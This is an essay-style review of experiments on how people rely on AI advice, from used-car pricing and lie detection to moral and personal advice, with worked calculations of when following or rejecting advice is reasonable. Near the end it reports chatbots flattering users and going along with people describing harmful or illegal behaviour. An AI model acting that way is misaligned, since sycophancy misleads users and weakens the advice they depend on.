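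Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported an apparently opposite result, which they called algorithm appreciation. Their participants made estimates, such as a person's weight from a photograph or a song's place in the charts, and then received advice. They gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from people. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and professionals with forecasting experience relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did.

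These results conflict less than their names suggest. Most of Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and they compared it with strangers, while many of Dietvorst's compared it with themselves. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) describe later work on what affects aversion. Noah Castelo and co-authors found more aversion in tasks people regard as subjective, and Dietvorst's team found less when people could make small adjustments to the algorithm's answer. Fu and Hanaki conclude that aversion is not a fixed bias and depends on how people see the algorithm.

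In one experiment, students read news articles that mixed human writing with text from GPT-2, an early language model, and estimated how much of each article a human had written. They moved their own estimates further towards ChatGPT's than towards other students'. They also gave linguists' advice more weight than other students' advice, but whether they gave it more weight than ChatGPT's varied between rounds. Students were more likely to use advice that was far from their first estimate, but they moved a smaller fraction of the way towards it.

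Aversion and appreciation describe how people treat one advisor compared with another, so neither is the same as relying too little or too much. Someone who moves 30% of the way towards a person's estimate and 45% of the way towards an algorithm's shows algorithm appreciation, but she still under-relies on the algorithm if moving 80% of the way would be best.

### How well people do with AI help

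In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, each of which measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

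Results varied widely around the average. Combining people and AI worsened performance on decision tasks, but worked significantly better on tasks that involved creating something. When the AI was better than people at a task, adding a person made the result worse, but when people were better, the combination outperformed both.

Difficulty telling good advice from bad would explain the losses, because people who follow a better advisor more or less at random score below it. People who are better than the AI at a task may also be better at noticing its mistakes, which would explain the gains. The losses alone don't show that people decided unreasonably, because participants often didn't know whether they or the AI were better at the task, while the researchers did.

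### Used-car prices

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. All had experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none were dealers or appraisers. Each saw 16 listings, with a verdict from GPT-5.1 alongside the photographs and specifications. Three independent car experts supplied the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on 12 of each participant's 16.

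Participants would have judged the price correctly 75% of the time by always following the AI. They went against it in 30.5% of their decisions, rejecting correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%. As a result, they were correct 75 − 20.8 + 9.7 = 63.9% of the time.

The participants had some ability to pick out bad advice. They rejected 39% of the wrong verdicts (9.7 out of 25) and 28% of the correct ones (20.8 out of 75). If they had rejected the same number at random, about 60% of their final answers would have been right, so picking out bad advice raised their accuracy by roughly 4 points. But rejecting verdicts on yes-or-no questions improves accuracy only if the person is right in more than half of those cases, and these participants were right in 32% of them (9.7 out of 30.5).

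These figures don't measure the reliance level, because participants saw the AI's verdict from the start, so someone who would have given the same answer anyway counts as having followed it. There was also no group without advice, so nobody knows how well participants would have done alone.

Rejecting so much advice made participants' answers less accurate, but it is harder to show that it was unreasonable. A tutorial introduced the AI's advice, but the published procedure includes no statement of how accurate it was. Participants couldn't learn this from experience because they never found out whether their answers were right. They also earned £2.50 whatever they answered. A participant who had bought several cars might well have thought she could judge their prices better than a chatbot. She under-relied by the outcome-based standard every time she rejected a correct verdict, but the experiment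 can't show that she under-relied by the expectation-based standard, because she was never given the information that would have made following the AI the better choice.

### Telling people how good the advisor is

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gave this information to half of their participants. They used transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. The 545 participants each read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could keep their own or switch. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

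The AI, based on GPT-4, had been right on 56% of 132 transcripts. Bhattacharya and colleagues chose the five transcripts each participant saw so that the AI's advice was right on one, two or three of them.

| Advisor's accuracy | Participants knew it? | Transcripts on which they switched | Change in their accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | no | 22% | −5 points | 26% |
| 20% | yes | 14% | +0.4 points | 25% |
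| 40% | no | 24% | −2 points | 38% |
| 40% | yes | 17% | +2 points | 44% |
| 60% | no | 25% | +10 points | 48% |
| 60% | yes | 23% | +10 points | 46% |

Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure prevented the worst advisor from doing harm. People who didn't know the advisor's accuracy became less accurate after seeing its guesses, while people who knew did not. But both groups ended up almost equally accurate. The informed group had started about 6 points lower, before anyone had heard of the AI, so its accuracy had less room to fall. The drop in switching, from 22% to 14%, is better evidence that disclosure worked.

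The informed participants should have switched even less. Suppose someone who has no idea who is genuine picks a contestant at random. The chance that she is right and a 20% advisor is wrong is 1/3 × 0.8, or about 27%. The chance that the advisor is right and she is wrong is 2/3 × 0.2, or about 13%. So when they disagree, even her random guess is twice as likely to be right as the advisor's. Unlike the car buyers, the informed participants had the relevant figure. They had just learned that the AI was right on one transcript in five, but they still adopted its guess on one transcript in seven, which is over-reliance by the expectation-based standard.

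The uninformed participants' choices are easier to defend. On average, they expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time, whichever advisor they had. That was close to the system's general accuracy of 56%, and it was too high for the worst advisor only because the experimenters had picked mainly transcripts on which the system failed.

Telling people how accurate the best advisor was didn't help them make more use of it. They would have been right 60% of the time if they had always adopted its guesses, but they were right less than half the time with or without this information. Participants who had this advisor were about 60% confident in their own guesses on average, although only about 37% of those guesses were right. Someone who believes she is as accurate as the AI has no reason to switch to its guess, so knowing the AI's accuracy is of limited use to a person who overrates her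 own.

### Saying "I don't know"

In most of these experiments, people have to answer, but outside the laboratory they can often admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how often people do this when an AI offers an answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered wrongly.

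In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The next three experiments also varied whether accuracy affected people's pay. When it did, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined. The table gives the results of the last two, in which the AI's answer was available on request or appeared automatically.

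| | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI on request:** declined | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| correct | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| **AI shown automatically:** declined | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| correct | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Under this payment rule, a person should answer only if she thinks she is more likely to be right than wrong. Judged by results, the AI made people much worse at deciding when to answer. Paid participants without it were right on 27% of the questions and wrong on 32%, and lost about half a cent per question. Those who could request the AI's answer were right on 16% and wrong on 76%, and lost 6 cents per question.

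Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the AI was usually wrong, people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But the participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen the questions to make the AI fail. When they tried the questions on three stronger models, including GPT-5.5, all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Someone used to such models could reasonably think an AI's answer to a film question was more likely to be right than wrong, and if so, answering was the better choice.

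The participants' confidence supports this reading. In one experiment, they rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without the AI or payment, their average confidence was 30 and they were right on 28% of the questions. With the AI, it was 76 and they were right on 10%. People therefore answered because they believed the AI, not because they had stopped caring whether they were right, so if they made a mistake, it was in believing the AI.

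Following the AI is harder to defend when the person would have known the answer. Across the unpaid conditions, correct answers fell from 27.5% without the AI to 9.2% with it. So on at least 18 of every 100 questions, the AI's answer replaced a correct one that the person would otherwise have given. Whether deferring was unreasonable depends on how sure the person would have been alone. The experiments can't establish that, because participants didn't have to commit to an answer before consulting the AI.

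The experiments also don't show whether people would stop declining the AI's advice when it is usually right. Doing so would often be a sensible response to better information.

### Going halfway on a pension

Some judgements have no single right answer but still have features a researcher can check. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among 11 investment products. Each participant then saw a randomly chosen AI recommendation, either an aggressive portfolio or a cautious one, and could change their own. A bonus depended on how the final portfolio performed in a simulation.

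About 81% of people changed their portfolio, and 95% of those moved it towards the recommendation. Among people who made a change, the average weight of advice was 0.51, so they moved about halfway to the recommendation on average. Counting the others as giving the advice no weight lowers the average to 0.41.

A simpler measure, the average distance between people's portfolios and the recommendation, makes the advice look less influential. That distance fell by only 21%, from 0.52 to 0.41, because people also made changes unrelated to the advice. Suppose a portfolio is 10 units from the recommendation, and its owner moves it 5 units towards the recommendation and 5 units in an unrelated, perpendicular direction. By Pythagoras's theorem, it is now √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 units away. The distance has fallen by only 29%, although she carried out half of what the AI recommended.

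Random assignment gives a third measure, which doesn't depend on anyone's starting point. On a scale from 0 (the cautious portfolio) to 1 (the aggressive one), Choi and colleagues found that people who saw the aggressive recommendation ended up 0.37 higher than people who saw the cautious one. Their investments had an expected return 1.2 percentage points higher and a standard deviation 2.1 points higher. The advice did not detectably change their expected return per unit of risk.

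No outcome-based standard fits this task, since a cautious person and a bold one can both choose well and end up with different portfolios. The 50% benchmark for combining estimates doesn't apply either, because a person and an AI may differ over how much risk to take without either being wrong. The AI was given only the table of products. Each participant also knew things that weren't in the table, such as her other savings and how she would feel about a loss, which gave her a good reason to move only part of the way toward the AI's recommendation.

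She also had another reason to be wary, though she probably didn't know it. Given the same information, GPT-4 Turbo produced the aggressive portfolio and GPT-4o produced the cautious one. Each model's portfolios also varied between attempts. The experiment used the portfolio each model produced most often, which accounted for only 32 of GPT-4 Turbo's 100 attempts and 16 of GPT-4o's.

Other participants resisted the advice for mistaken reasons. After the task, 27% said that their original portfolio had offered both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for only 3%. Those who wrongly believed it moved about 14% of the way from their original portfolio to the AI's, compared with 26% for everyone else. The table contained all the figures they needed, so this looks like genuine under-reliance. But Choi and colleagues asked the question after participants had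 chosen, and some may have come to think better of their own portfolio because they had decided to keep it.

### Explanations

Designers have tried several ways to improve how people rely on AI. These can change how much people follow the AI, how well they tell good advice from bad, or both. The used-car experiment split its participants into four groups of 60. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. A second also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, a third saw the overall verdict with a short explanation, and the fourth saw all of these.

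| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Judged the price correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| overall verdict | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| overall verdict, explained | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| overall and separate verdicts, all explained | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

People with more information scored higher mainly because they followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. They followed correct advice more often than wrong advice by about 12 points in three of the groups and 8 in the other, so the extra information hardly changed how well they told the two apart. If the AI had been worse than its users, the same information would probably have lowered their scores.

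Explanations don't always increase reliance. In the pension experiment, a short paragraph explaining the recommended portfolio had no clear effect on how far people moved toward it. A 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and co-authors found that AI advice improved people's performance, but that explaining the advice brought no further improvement.

The explanations in the used-car experiment, like most of those Fok and Weld examined, did little to help people check the AI's verdict. They may even distract people from looking at the case. In an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors, people who could see how a model worked were sometimes less likely to notice its large mistakes.

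An explanation can also sound right but misrepresent what the model did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, or how coherent and understandable it seems to people, from its faithfulness to the model's processing. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can give users unwarranted confidence in the model.

However, flaws in an explanation can be useful. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an experiment by Sunnie Kim and co-authors (2025) in which inconsistencies within a language model's explanation made people rely less on its wrong answers in particular. The inconsistencies helped people distinguish wrong answers from right ones, because a contradiction gives readers a reason to doubt one answer without doubting the rest.

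### Advice on request

People who see an AI's answer before thinking about the question may be biased by it. Letting them request the answer instead might avoid this. The first experiment in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested this idea with 80 people, who looked at 160 pairs of photographs and decided whether each pair showed the same man. The AI's verdict was on the screen from the start for half of the pairs, and participants could press a key to see it for the other half. The AI was right 92.5% of the time, but participants knew only that it could be wrong.

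They asked for the verdict on 26.5% of the pairs where they had the choice. Their overall accuracy was about the same whether the verdict was available on request or appeared automatically. They agreed with the AI more often when they asked for its verdict than when it appeared automatically, and less often when they didn't ask. These effects cancelled out. With advice on request, people did slightly worse on pairs where the AI was right and perhaps slightly better where it was wrong.

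Participants agreed with the AI more often after asking for its verdict, which the experimenters describe as over-reliance. But participants presumably asked about the pairs they found hardest, and it is sensible to follow a good advisor more often when one's own view is weak. Not asking may have hurt their accuracy more, since checking the verdict took one keypress and people who hadn't seen it made more mistakes on the pairs where the AI was right.

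Alicia von Schenk and co-authors found a similar split in a lie-detection experiment that Bhattacharya and colleagues describe. Von Schenk's team offered people an algorithm that was right 67% of the time, without telling them its accuracy. Only a minority chose to use it, and those who did almost always followed it. Offering advice on request changed who followed the algorithm, but those who asked for it showed little sign of rejecting its wrong answers more often than its right ones.

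Making advice optional has less effect when people nearly always want it. In one of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, unpaid participants requested the AI's answer on an average of 5.3 of the six film questions. They declined to answer questions about as rarely as people in the next experiment, who always saw the AI's answer.

### Warnings and payment

Chatbots often carry a notice that they can make mistakes. *Interacting with fallible AI* tested a stronger warning, which told people to stay sceptical and review every piece of advice, and found that it made them perform worse. Some participants sorted coloured shapes into two categories by hidden rules, and others separated real photographs from AI-generated ones.

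People who received the warning did not differ in reported trust or distrust from those who received neutral instructions. Both groups reported more trust and less distrust after the AI's advice had deteriorated, the opposite of what the experimenters had predicted.

Such a warning doesn't help people pick out the wrong advice, so at best it makes them follow the AI less, which helps only if they had been following it too much. It may not even do that. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Matthew Fysh and Markus Bindemann found that an AI's verdicts influenced even people who had been told to ignore them.

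In the experiments on film questions, people followed the AI less when they were paid for accuracy. When the AI was available on request, paid participants consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants, and 16% of their answers were correct, compared with 11%. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, paid participants got 14% right and unpaid participants 7%, so payment must also have led people to reject answers they had been shown. In both experiments, payment made no difference to the accuracy of people without the AI.

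Payment may have raised scores without making people better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The AI was wrong nearly every time, so anything that made people follow it less would have raised their scores, even if they rejected its answers at random. Testing whether payment makes people more discerning would require an AI that is often right as well as often wrong. The sums were also small, and even with payment, people with the AI declined far fewer questions than people without it.

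### Judging how sure the AI is

To tell good advice from bad, people need information that differs between the two. An AI's confidence is the obvious candidate, but users often have to infer it from other information on the screen. In the used-car experiment, they seem to have inferred it from whether the verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications agreed. When the two verdicts agreed, people who could see this followed 80.0% of the correct advice and caught 25.0% of the errors. People who saw only the overall verdict followed 70.8% of the correct advice and caught 37.5% of the errors.

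The experimenters set the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed, so agreement did not indicate accuracy. Participants could not have known this, and it is reasonable to take agreement as a sign of accuracy when two assessors make unrelated errors. Both verdicts on the cars came from the same model, so they may well have shared its mistakes. A user would have to know this and see why it matters to discount the agreement correctly.

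People did not treat disagreement between the two verdicts as a warning. When the verdicts conflicted, people who could see the conflict followed 69.4% of the correct advice and caught 46.7% of the errors, compared with 68.8% and 46.2% for those who couldn't. Ignoring the conflict did no harm here because conflicts did not predict errors. They might in other systems, and designers who know that they do would probably have to tell users.

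Three earlier face-matching studies showed people the AI's score for how similar two faces were, and none found that the score stopped them from following wrong advice. One reason may be that a similarity score isn't a probability, though it is easy to mistake for one. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, each score was 1 minus the model's measure of the distance between two faces, so a distance of 0.75 became a similarity of 25%. This doesn't mean there was a 25% chance that the photographs showed the same man.

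People respond more readily to an AI's general reputation. In an experiment by Eesha Kokje and co-authors, the AI's real accuracy never changed, but participants followed it more when they had been led to think it was highly accurate and less when they had been led to think it was inaccurate. Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock found that people also adjusted to an AI's real accuracy without being told what it was. Both results concern how much people follow an AI overall, which is easier to get right than deciding which of its answers to reject.

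*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a few experiments in which people became better at deciding which AI answers to reject when they were given the AI's uncertainty about the current case, or information about the kinds of case on which it tends to be right. Shuai Ma and co-authors (2023) also estimated how likely the user was to be right on each case. That would have helped the participants who judged the television contestants, since knowing the best advisor's 60% accuracy was of little use to people who wrongly believed they could match it.

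## Moral and personal advice, where there is no answer key

A mother asks an AI whether to take a promotion that would pay her £15,000 a year more after tax but take away eight hours a week with her children. A researcher could grade the AI's factual claims, such as how much tax she would pay or how often people in the new job work at weekends. But over 48 working weeks she would give up 384 hours with her children, so the promotion would pay her about £39 for each hour. Whether that is enough depends on how much she values the time, so the same recommendation could be right for her and wrong for a colleague with the same offer.

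An outcome-based standard can't be applied here because there is no answer key for counting how often the advice is right. An expectation-based standard still can, since a person can ask which choice best serves her own values given what she knows. But the AI's accuracy on other questions is little evidence that it has weighed those values correctly.

Moral questions are harder still, because they affect other people and because a person's values may be mistaken. Advice to cheat a relative might fit the values of someone who cares only about money, but it would still be bad advice. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers, and those who think such answers exist have no agreed list of them to grade an advisor against.

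### What could replace the answer key

Advice can come with reasons that the person is able to assess. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) gives the example of a woman whose friend warns her against buying an expensive mountain bike. The friend is no authority on her taste in bikes, but reminds her that she only wants one for a flat, paved five-mile ride to work. She can see for herself that this is a good reason. But a language model can produce good-sounding reasons for either side. For their experiments, Landes and colleagues had GPT-4o argue both for keeping a promise to sell an uncle a laptop and for breaking it. Someone who reads only one of those arguments has not assessed the reasons for the other choice.

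For personal questions, a natural way to judge advice is by whether it fits the person's considered values, the ones she would still endorse after thinking them through. An advisor has to know those values to meet this criterion, and for moral questions, fitting them isn't enough.

Consistency is easier to check. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that language models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas and answered "no" more often than "yes". With such a model, a user might get "no" both when she asks whether to stay in her job and when she asks whether to leave it. She can test for this in a minute by asking both questions. Consistent answers are only weak evidence of good advice, though, because a callous advisor can also be consistent.

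People's well-being or regret after a choice comes too late to guide it, and they can regret a reasonable decision that turned out badly. But results from many people could show the next user, before she decides, which advisors tend to help. Experts can also rate the advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared advice from language models with top-voted advice from Reddit and ranked the models' advice significantly higher. Such ratings are evidence that a model's typical advice is sound, but the experts don't know how much a particular reader values an hour with her children.

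### Deferring on moral questions

Some philosophers welcome artificial moral advisors. Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen have argued that such an advisor could help correct its users' biases, and Eric Dietrich has proposed that machines take over moral decisions completely. The argument is that if a system judges better than people do, people will act better by following it.

Most philosophers who write about moral deference are less comfortable with it. Landes and colleagues say there is something odd about believing that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says so. Alison Hills objects that people who defer don't develop moral understanding of their own. Others call deference inauthentic or unvirtuous, or argue that it leaves a person with less to contribute to her moral community.

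These objections mostly concern what deferring does to the person who defers, so they are weaker when somebody else would suffer from her mistakes. A hospital official who decides which patient gets the next place on a kidney waiting list should not make worse choices to grow morally. If she had good reason to think an advisor's verdicts on such cases were better than hers, the patients could fairly demand that she follow the advice.

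It is hard to see how the official would get that reason. Somebody has to grade the advisor's past answers to establish its track record. If she grades them by her own moral judgement, the advisor will look reliable to the extent that it agrees with her, and each answer that could have corrected her will count against it. She can partly escape this circle if the advisor does well on cases where nearly everyone agrees, or points out something she had missed and then recognises as important. That would justify giving its verdict some weight, as the total evidence view recommends, but would rarely justify preemption.

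Landes and colleagues prefer that people change their minds only because of the reasons given in the advice. If they do, it doesn't matter whether a language model cares about the truth, because they are relying on their own judgement of what it wrote.

### An advisor modelled on criminals

In *Zombies in the Loop?*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2021) gave people ethical advice from sources that ought to have differed in credibility. Participants imagined choosing between a friend and a stranger. In one version, they were recruiters who felt obliged to a friend but thought the stranger more suitable for the job. An advisor told them either that favouring the friend was ethically acceptable or that it was not, with the advice assigned at random. Across three experiments, the researchers analysed answers from 1,593 Americans who had passed a comprehension question. The table shows the share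 who leaned towards the friend.

| Advisor | Told it was acceptable | Told it was unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| impartial person | 43% | 23% |
| algorithm modelled on impartial people | 34% | 20% |
| algorithm with an unknown basis | 32% | 21% |
| algorithm modelled on convicted criminals | 36% | 15% |
| convicted criminal | 27% | 28% |

Participants ignored the convict, but when an algorithm imitated convicts, they followed it about as much as they followed an impartial person. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people trust AI too much. It is hard to defend both reactions together. A model of many convicts might average out the oddities of one, but that seems too little to explain a gap this large. But the mistake could lie in either reaction. Krügel and colleagues admit that criminals may know what is right and fail to do it. If so, participants treated the human convict unfairly.

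The comparison between convict and algorithm is also weaker than it looks. Krügel and colleagues ran all the sessions with the criminal algorithm before those with the human convict, so participants were not randomly assigned to one or the other. The choices were hypothetical, and everyone earned $1.25 whatever they answered.

After the experiments, only about a quarter of participants said they would have judged differently without the advice, while more than half thought that most other participants would have. Krügel and colleagues see a potential for self-deception in this. But the table is compatible with the algorithms having changed the choices of only 11% to 21% of people. Participants may therefore have been roughly right about the advice's effect on themselves but overestimated its effect on others.

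Other research also finds that people's opinion of a moral advisor is a poor predictor of whether they follow its advice. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human advisors more than AI but still tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* (Böhm, Jörling and colleagues, 2023) studied advice on personal matters such as quitting smoking and saving money. People who knew that an AI had written the advice thought its author less competent, but they did not view the advice, or following it, less favourably.

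### Do the reasons persuade people?

If trust in the advisor doesn't explain why people follow moral advice, the reasons given in the advice might. Landes and colleagues tested this with everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds it would sell for $300 online. In the first experiment, 189 people read either selfish or altruistic advice on six such dilemmas. The advice shifted their answers by roughly 13 to 15 points on a 100-point scale, and it made no clear difference whether they thought ChatGPT or a philosopher had written it.

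In the second experiment, 490 people first asked a system called AdviceAI their own questions. Half got useful answers and half got nonsense. For example, AdviceAI recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant to one person who asked how to handle lazy teammates. It then gave everyone sensible advice on a dilemma they had already answered. People who had seen the nonsense rated AdviceAI much lower, but Landes and colleagues found no sign that its advice influenced them less.

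That would be reasonable if people were judging the advice by its reasons, since a good reason from a bad source is still a good reason. The third experiment casts some doubt on whether they were. AdviceAI recommended the selfish option to 663 people, giving some good reasons, some no reasons, and some absurd ones, such as that laptops become sentient and might resent a low price. The recommendation without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option, which was not significantly less than the recommendation with good reasons did. The recommendation with absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each piece of advice as long as it seems good enough.

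However, participants didn't need an AI to explain why $300 is better than $200. The version without reasons also restated the dilemma, including the higher offer, so they could easily have supplied the missing reason themselves. A dilemma in which the decisive consideration is hard to think of would better test whether people respond to reasons. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found, like Landes and colleagues, that advice influenced people even without reasons. But in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), unexplained recommendations from an AI had less effect on moral judgements than recommendations with reasoning, which had about as much effect as social pressure from other people.

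Being persuaded is not evidence that the advice is right. GPT-4o moved people towards whichever side it argued for, keeping the promise or breaking it, so a person can't tell from her own change of mind which answer is better. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The better a system can argue for either side, the less a person learns from finding it convincing. She learns more if she has it argue the opposite case just as hard and then compares the two.

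### Advice as permission

Sometimes advice contains nothing the person didn't already know. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. Each point was worth £0.50, and one participant in ten received the money. Before reporting, most participants read a short text that encouraged either honesty or lying. People wrote some of these texts, and GPT-J, an open-source language model the researchers had trained on the human texts, wrote the others.

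If everyone had been honest, the reports would have averaged about 3.5.

| Advice (source not disclosed) | Written by AI | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| encouraged honesty | 4.00 | 3.92 |
| encouraged lying | 4.59 | 4.58 |

People who read no advice averaged 3.98, so some of them lied without encouragement. Advice to lie raised the average exaggeration from about half a point to 1.1 points, and advice to be honest had no effect. Telling people that an AI had written the advice to lie made no difference (4.61). People who weren't told guessed the source correctly half the time, no better than chance.

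Participants knew what they had rolled and what each answer would pay, so the advice can't have helped them work out what to do. It seems to have served as permission to lie. Among participants who knew who had written their advice, those encouraged to lie rated exaggerating as more justifiable (41 out of 100) than those encouraged to be honest (28). This would also explain why only the advice to lie worked, since people only need permission for things they already want to do. Yet the people encouraged to lie still rated the appropriateness of exaggerating at only 34 out of 100 on average. Many who followed the advice were therefore probably acting against their own view of what was right, which counts against it on the criterion of considered values.

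### A rule with no purpose

People in an experiment from Bonn and Nottingham obeyed an AI even though obeying cost them money. In *AI versus humans as authority figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026), 977 Americans saw 20 coins on a screen, each worth 10 cents. One coin vanished every second until the participant pressed a button and kept the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign on the screen turned into a plus, which took 12 seconds and so cost $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one.

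When participants had read that ChatGPT chose the rule, 64.3% followed it, compared with 63.9% when they had read that another user of the recruitment website chose it. Suri and colleagues had predicted that more people would obey the human. Participants felt much less close to ChatGPT than to other users (3.9 against 5.7 on an 11-point scale), and their trust in whichever had set the rule was slightly below neutral.

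Following a rule is different from taking advice, and participants had no reason to think ChatGPT knew anything about the coins that they didn't. Waiting was plainly a mistake for anyone who wanted only money. Others may think people should follow rules, or may want to do what most people would approve of, in which case they paid $1.20 for something they cared about.

It is less clear that they were obeying ChatGPT. The rule appeared in the researchers' instructions regardless of who had supposedly chosen it, so participants may have felt that the researchers wanted them to wait. In similar experiments where the researchers set the rule themselves, about 51% to 65% of people complied. A third group whose rule came from a random draw would help show whether the source mattered.

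### Choosing an advisor who agrees

Outside the laboratory, people choose their advisors, and they may choose ones that tell them what they want to hear. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* tested this with 121 people in the US and Britain, who first filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read replies from three AI advisors to each of eight dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has to choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing a presentation for work. Suppose a participant valued caring for others above achievement. The three advisors would then have replied as follows:

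- Go to the party, because being there shows that you care.
- Go to the party, because it will strengthen your reputation.
- Stay at home, because you will be a better friend in the long run if you don't overextend yourself.

When choosing which advisor they would want to ask, participants picked the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision in 40% of cases. They picked the one that matched both in 31%, and the one that matched only their decision in 29%. The preference for the dissenting advisor disappeared when participants considered using the same advisors for new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job applicants. They also became more reluctant to use any of the advisors, turning down all three in 12% of cases when the advisor would only be consulted and in 38% when it would act for them.

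Participants' preference for an advisor that contradicted them may not mean they wanted more than agreement, because the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire and built the advisors around it. A woman who puts her friends first may still want to stay at home and work that evening. An advisor that recommends this, and tells her it is for the sake of the friendship, would give her the most comfortable answer of the three. To tell whether people were seeking a challenge or an excuse, the researchers would have had to ask them what they wanted to do before showing them any advice.

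Real chatbots may do little to challenge the people they advise. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots tended to go along with people who asked for personal advice, even when those people described harmful or illegal behaviour (reported in HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?*, 2026). *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that follow-up experiments by Cheng's team showed such advice can make people less inclined to act considerately in a conflict.

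Whether an advisor's agreement is evidence that a choice fits a person's values depends on how often the advisor would have agreed if the choice were wrong. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60% chance that leaving her job is right by her own considered values. A frank friend who knows her well would agree 80% of the time if leaving is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. The friend's agreement multiplies the odds by four, from 1.5 to 6, and raises the probability to about 86%. A flattering chatbot would agree 95% of the time if leaving is right and 90% of the time if it is wrong. Its agreement raises the probability only to 61%, so she learns almost nothing. She should take notice if the chatbot disagrees, because the probability then drops to 43%.

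A person asking a chatbot for advice can learn more from its agreement if she hides which option she prefers. If the question is about a quarrel, she can describe it from the other person's side and see whether the chatbot then agrees with that person.

### Are people better off for following the advice?

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of personal advice so far, in which 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group, who had received advice about hobbies.

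The advice on problems had no measurable benefit over the chat about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, and by the follow-up the two groups did not differ. People who said they had followed the advice reported larger gains in well-being than those who hadn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues could not randomly assign people to follow the advice, and people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

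This doesn't show that the advice was useless. Everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so nobody knows how people with the same problems would have fared without one. General well-being is also a rough measure of whether somebody was right to ask for a transfer or make up with a sister. Some good decisions, such as leaving an unhappy marriage, may well make people feel worse for longer than three weeks.

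Participants followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, almost as often as trivial advice. Luettgau and colleagues take this as a sign that people misjudge the limits of AI. But high stakes alone don't justify rejecting advice. The chatbot rarely produced harmful advice, and the researchers found no link between the stakes and how often it did so. Without their safety filter, fewer than 1% of participants would have seen even one potentially harmful message. The figures therefore don't establish over-reliance by the expectation-based standard, but they don't rule it out, because advice can be poor without being harmful.

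Giving the chatbot personal information about the participant raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Participants whose chatbot had this information also reported slightly higher well-being at the follow-up than those whose chatbot did not. Both effects were small, but together they suggest that the information made the advice fit people's lives better, not just sound more convincing. Less encouragingly, people also followed advice more often when the chatbot flattered them, although this came from an exploratory analysis and the flattery may not be the cause.

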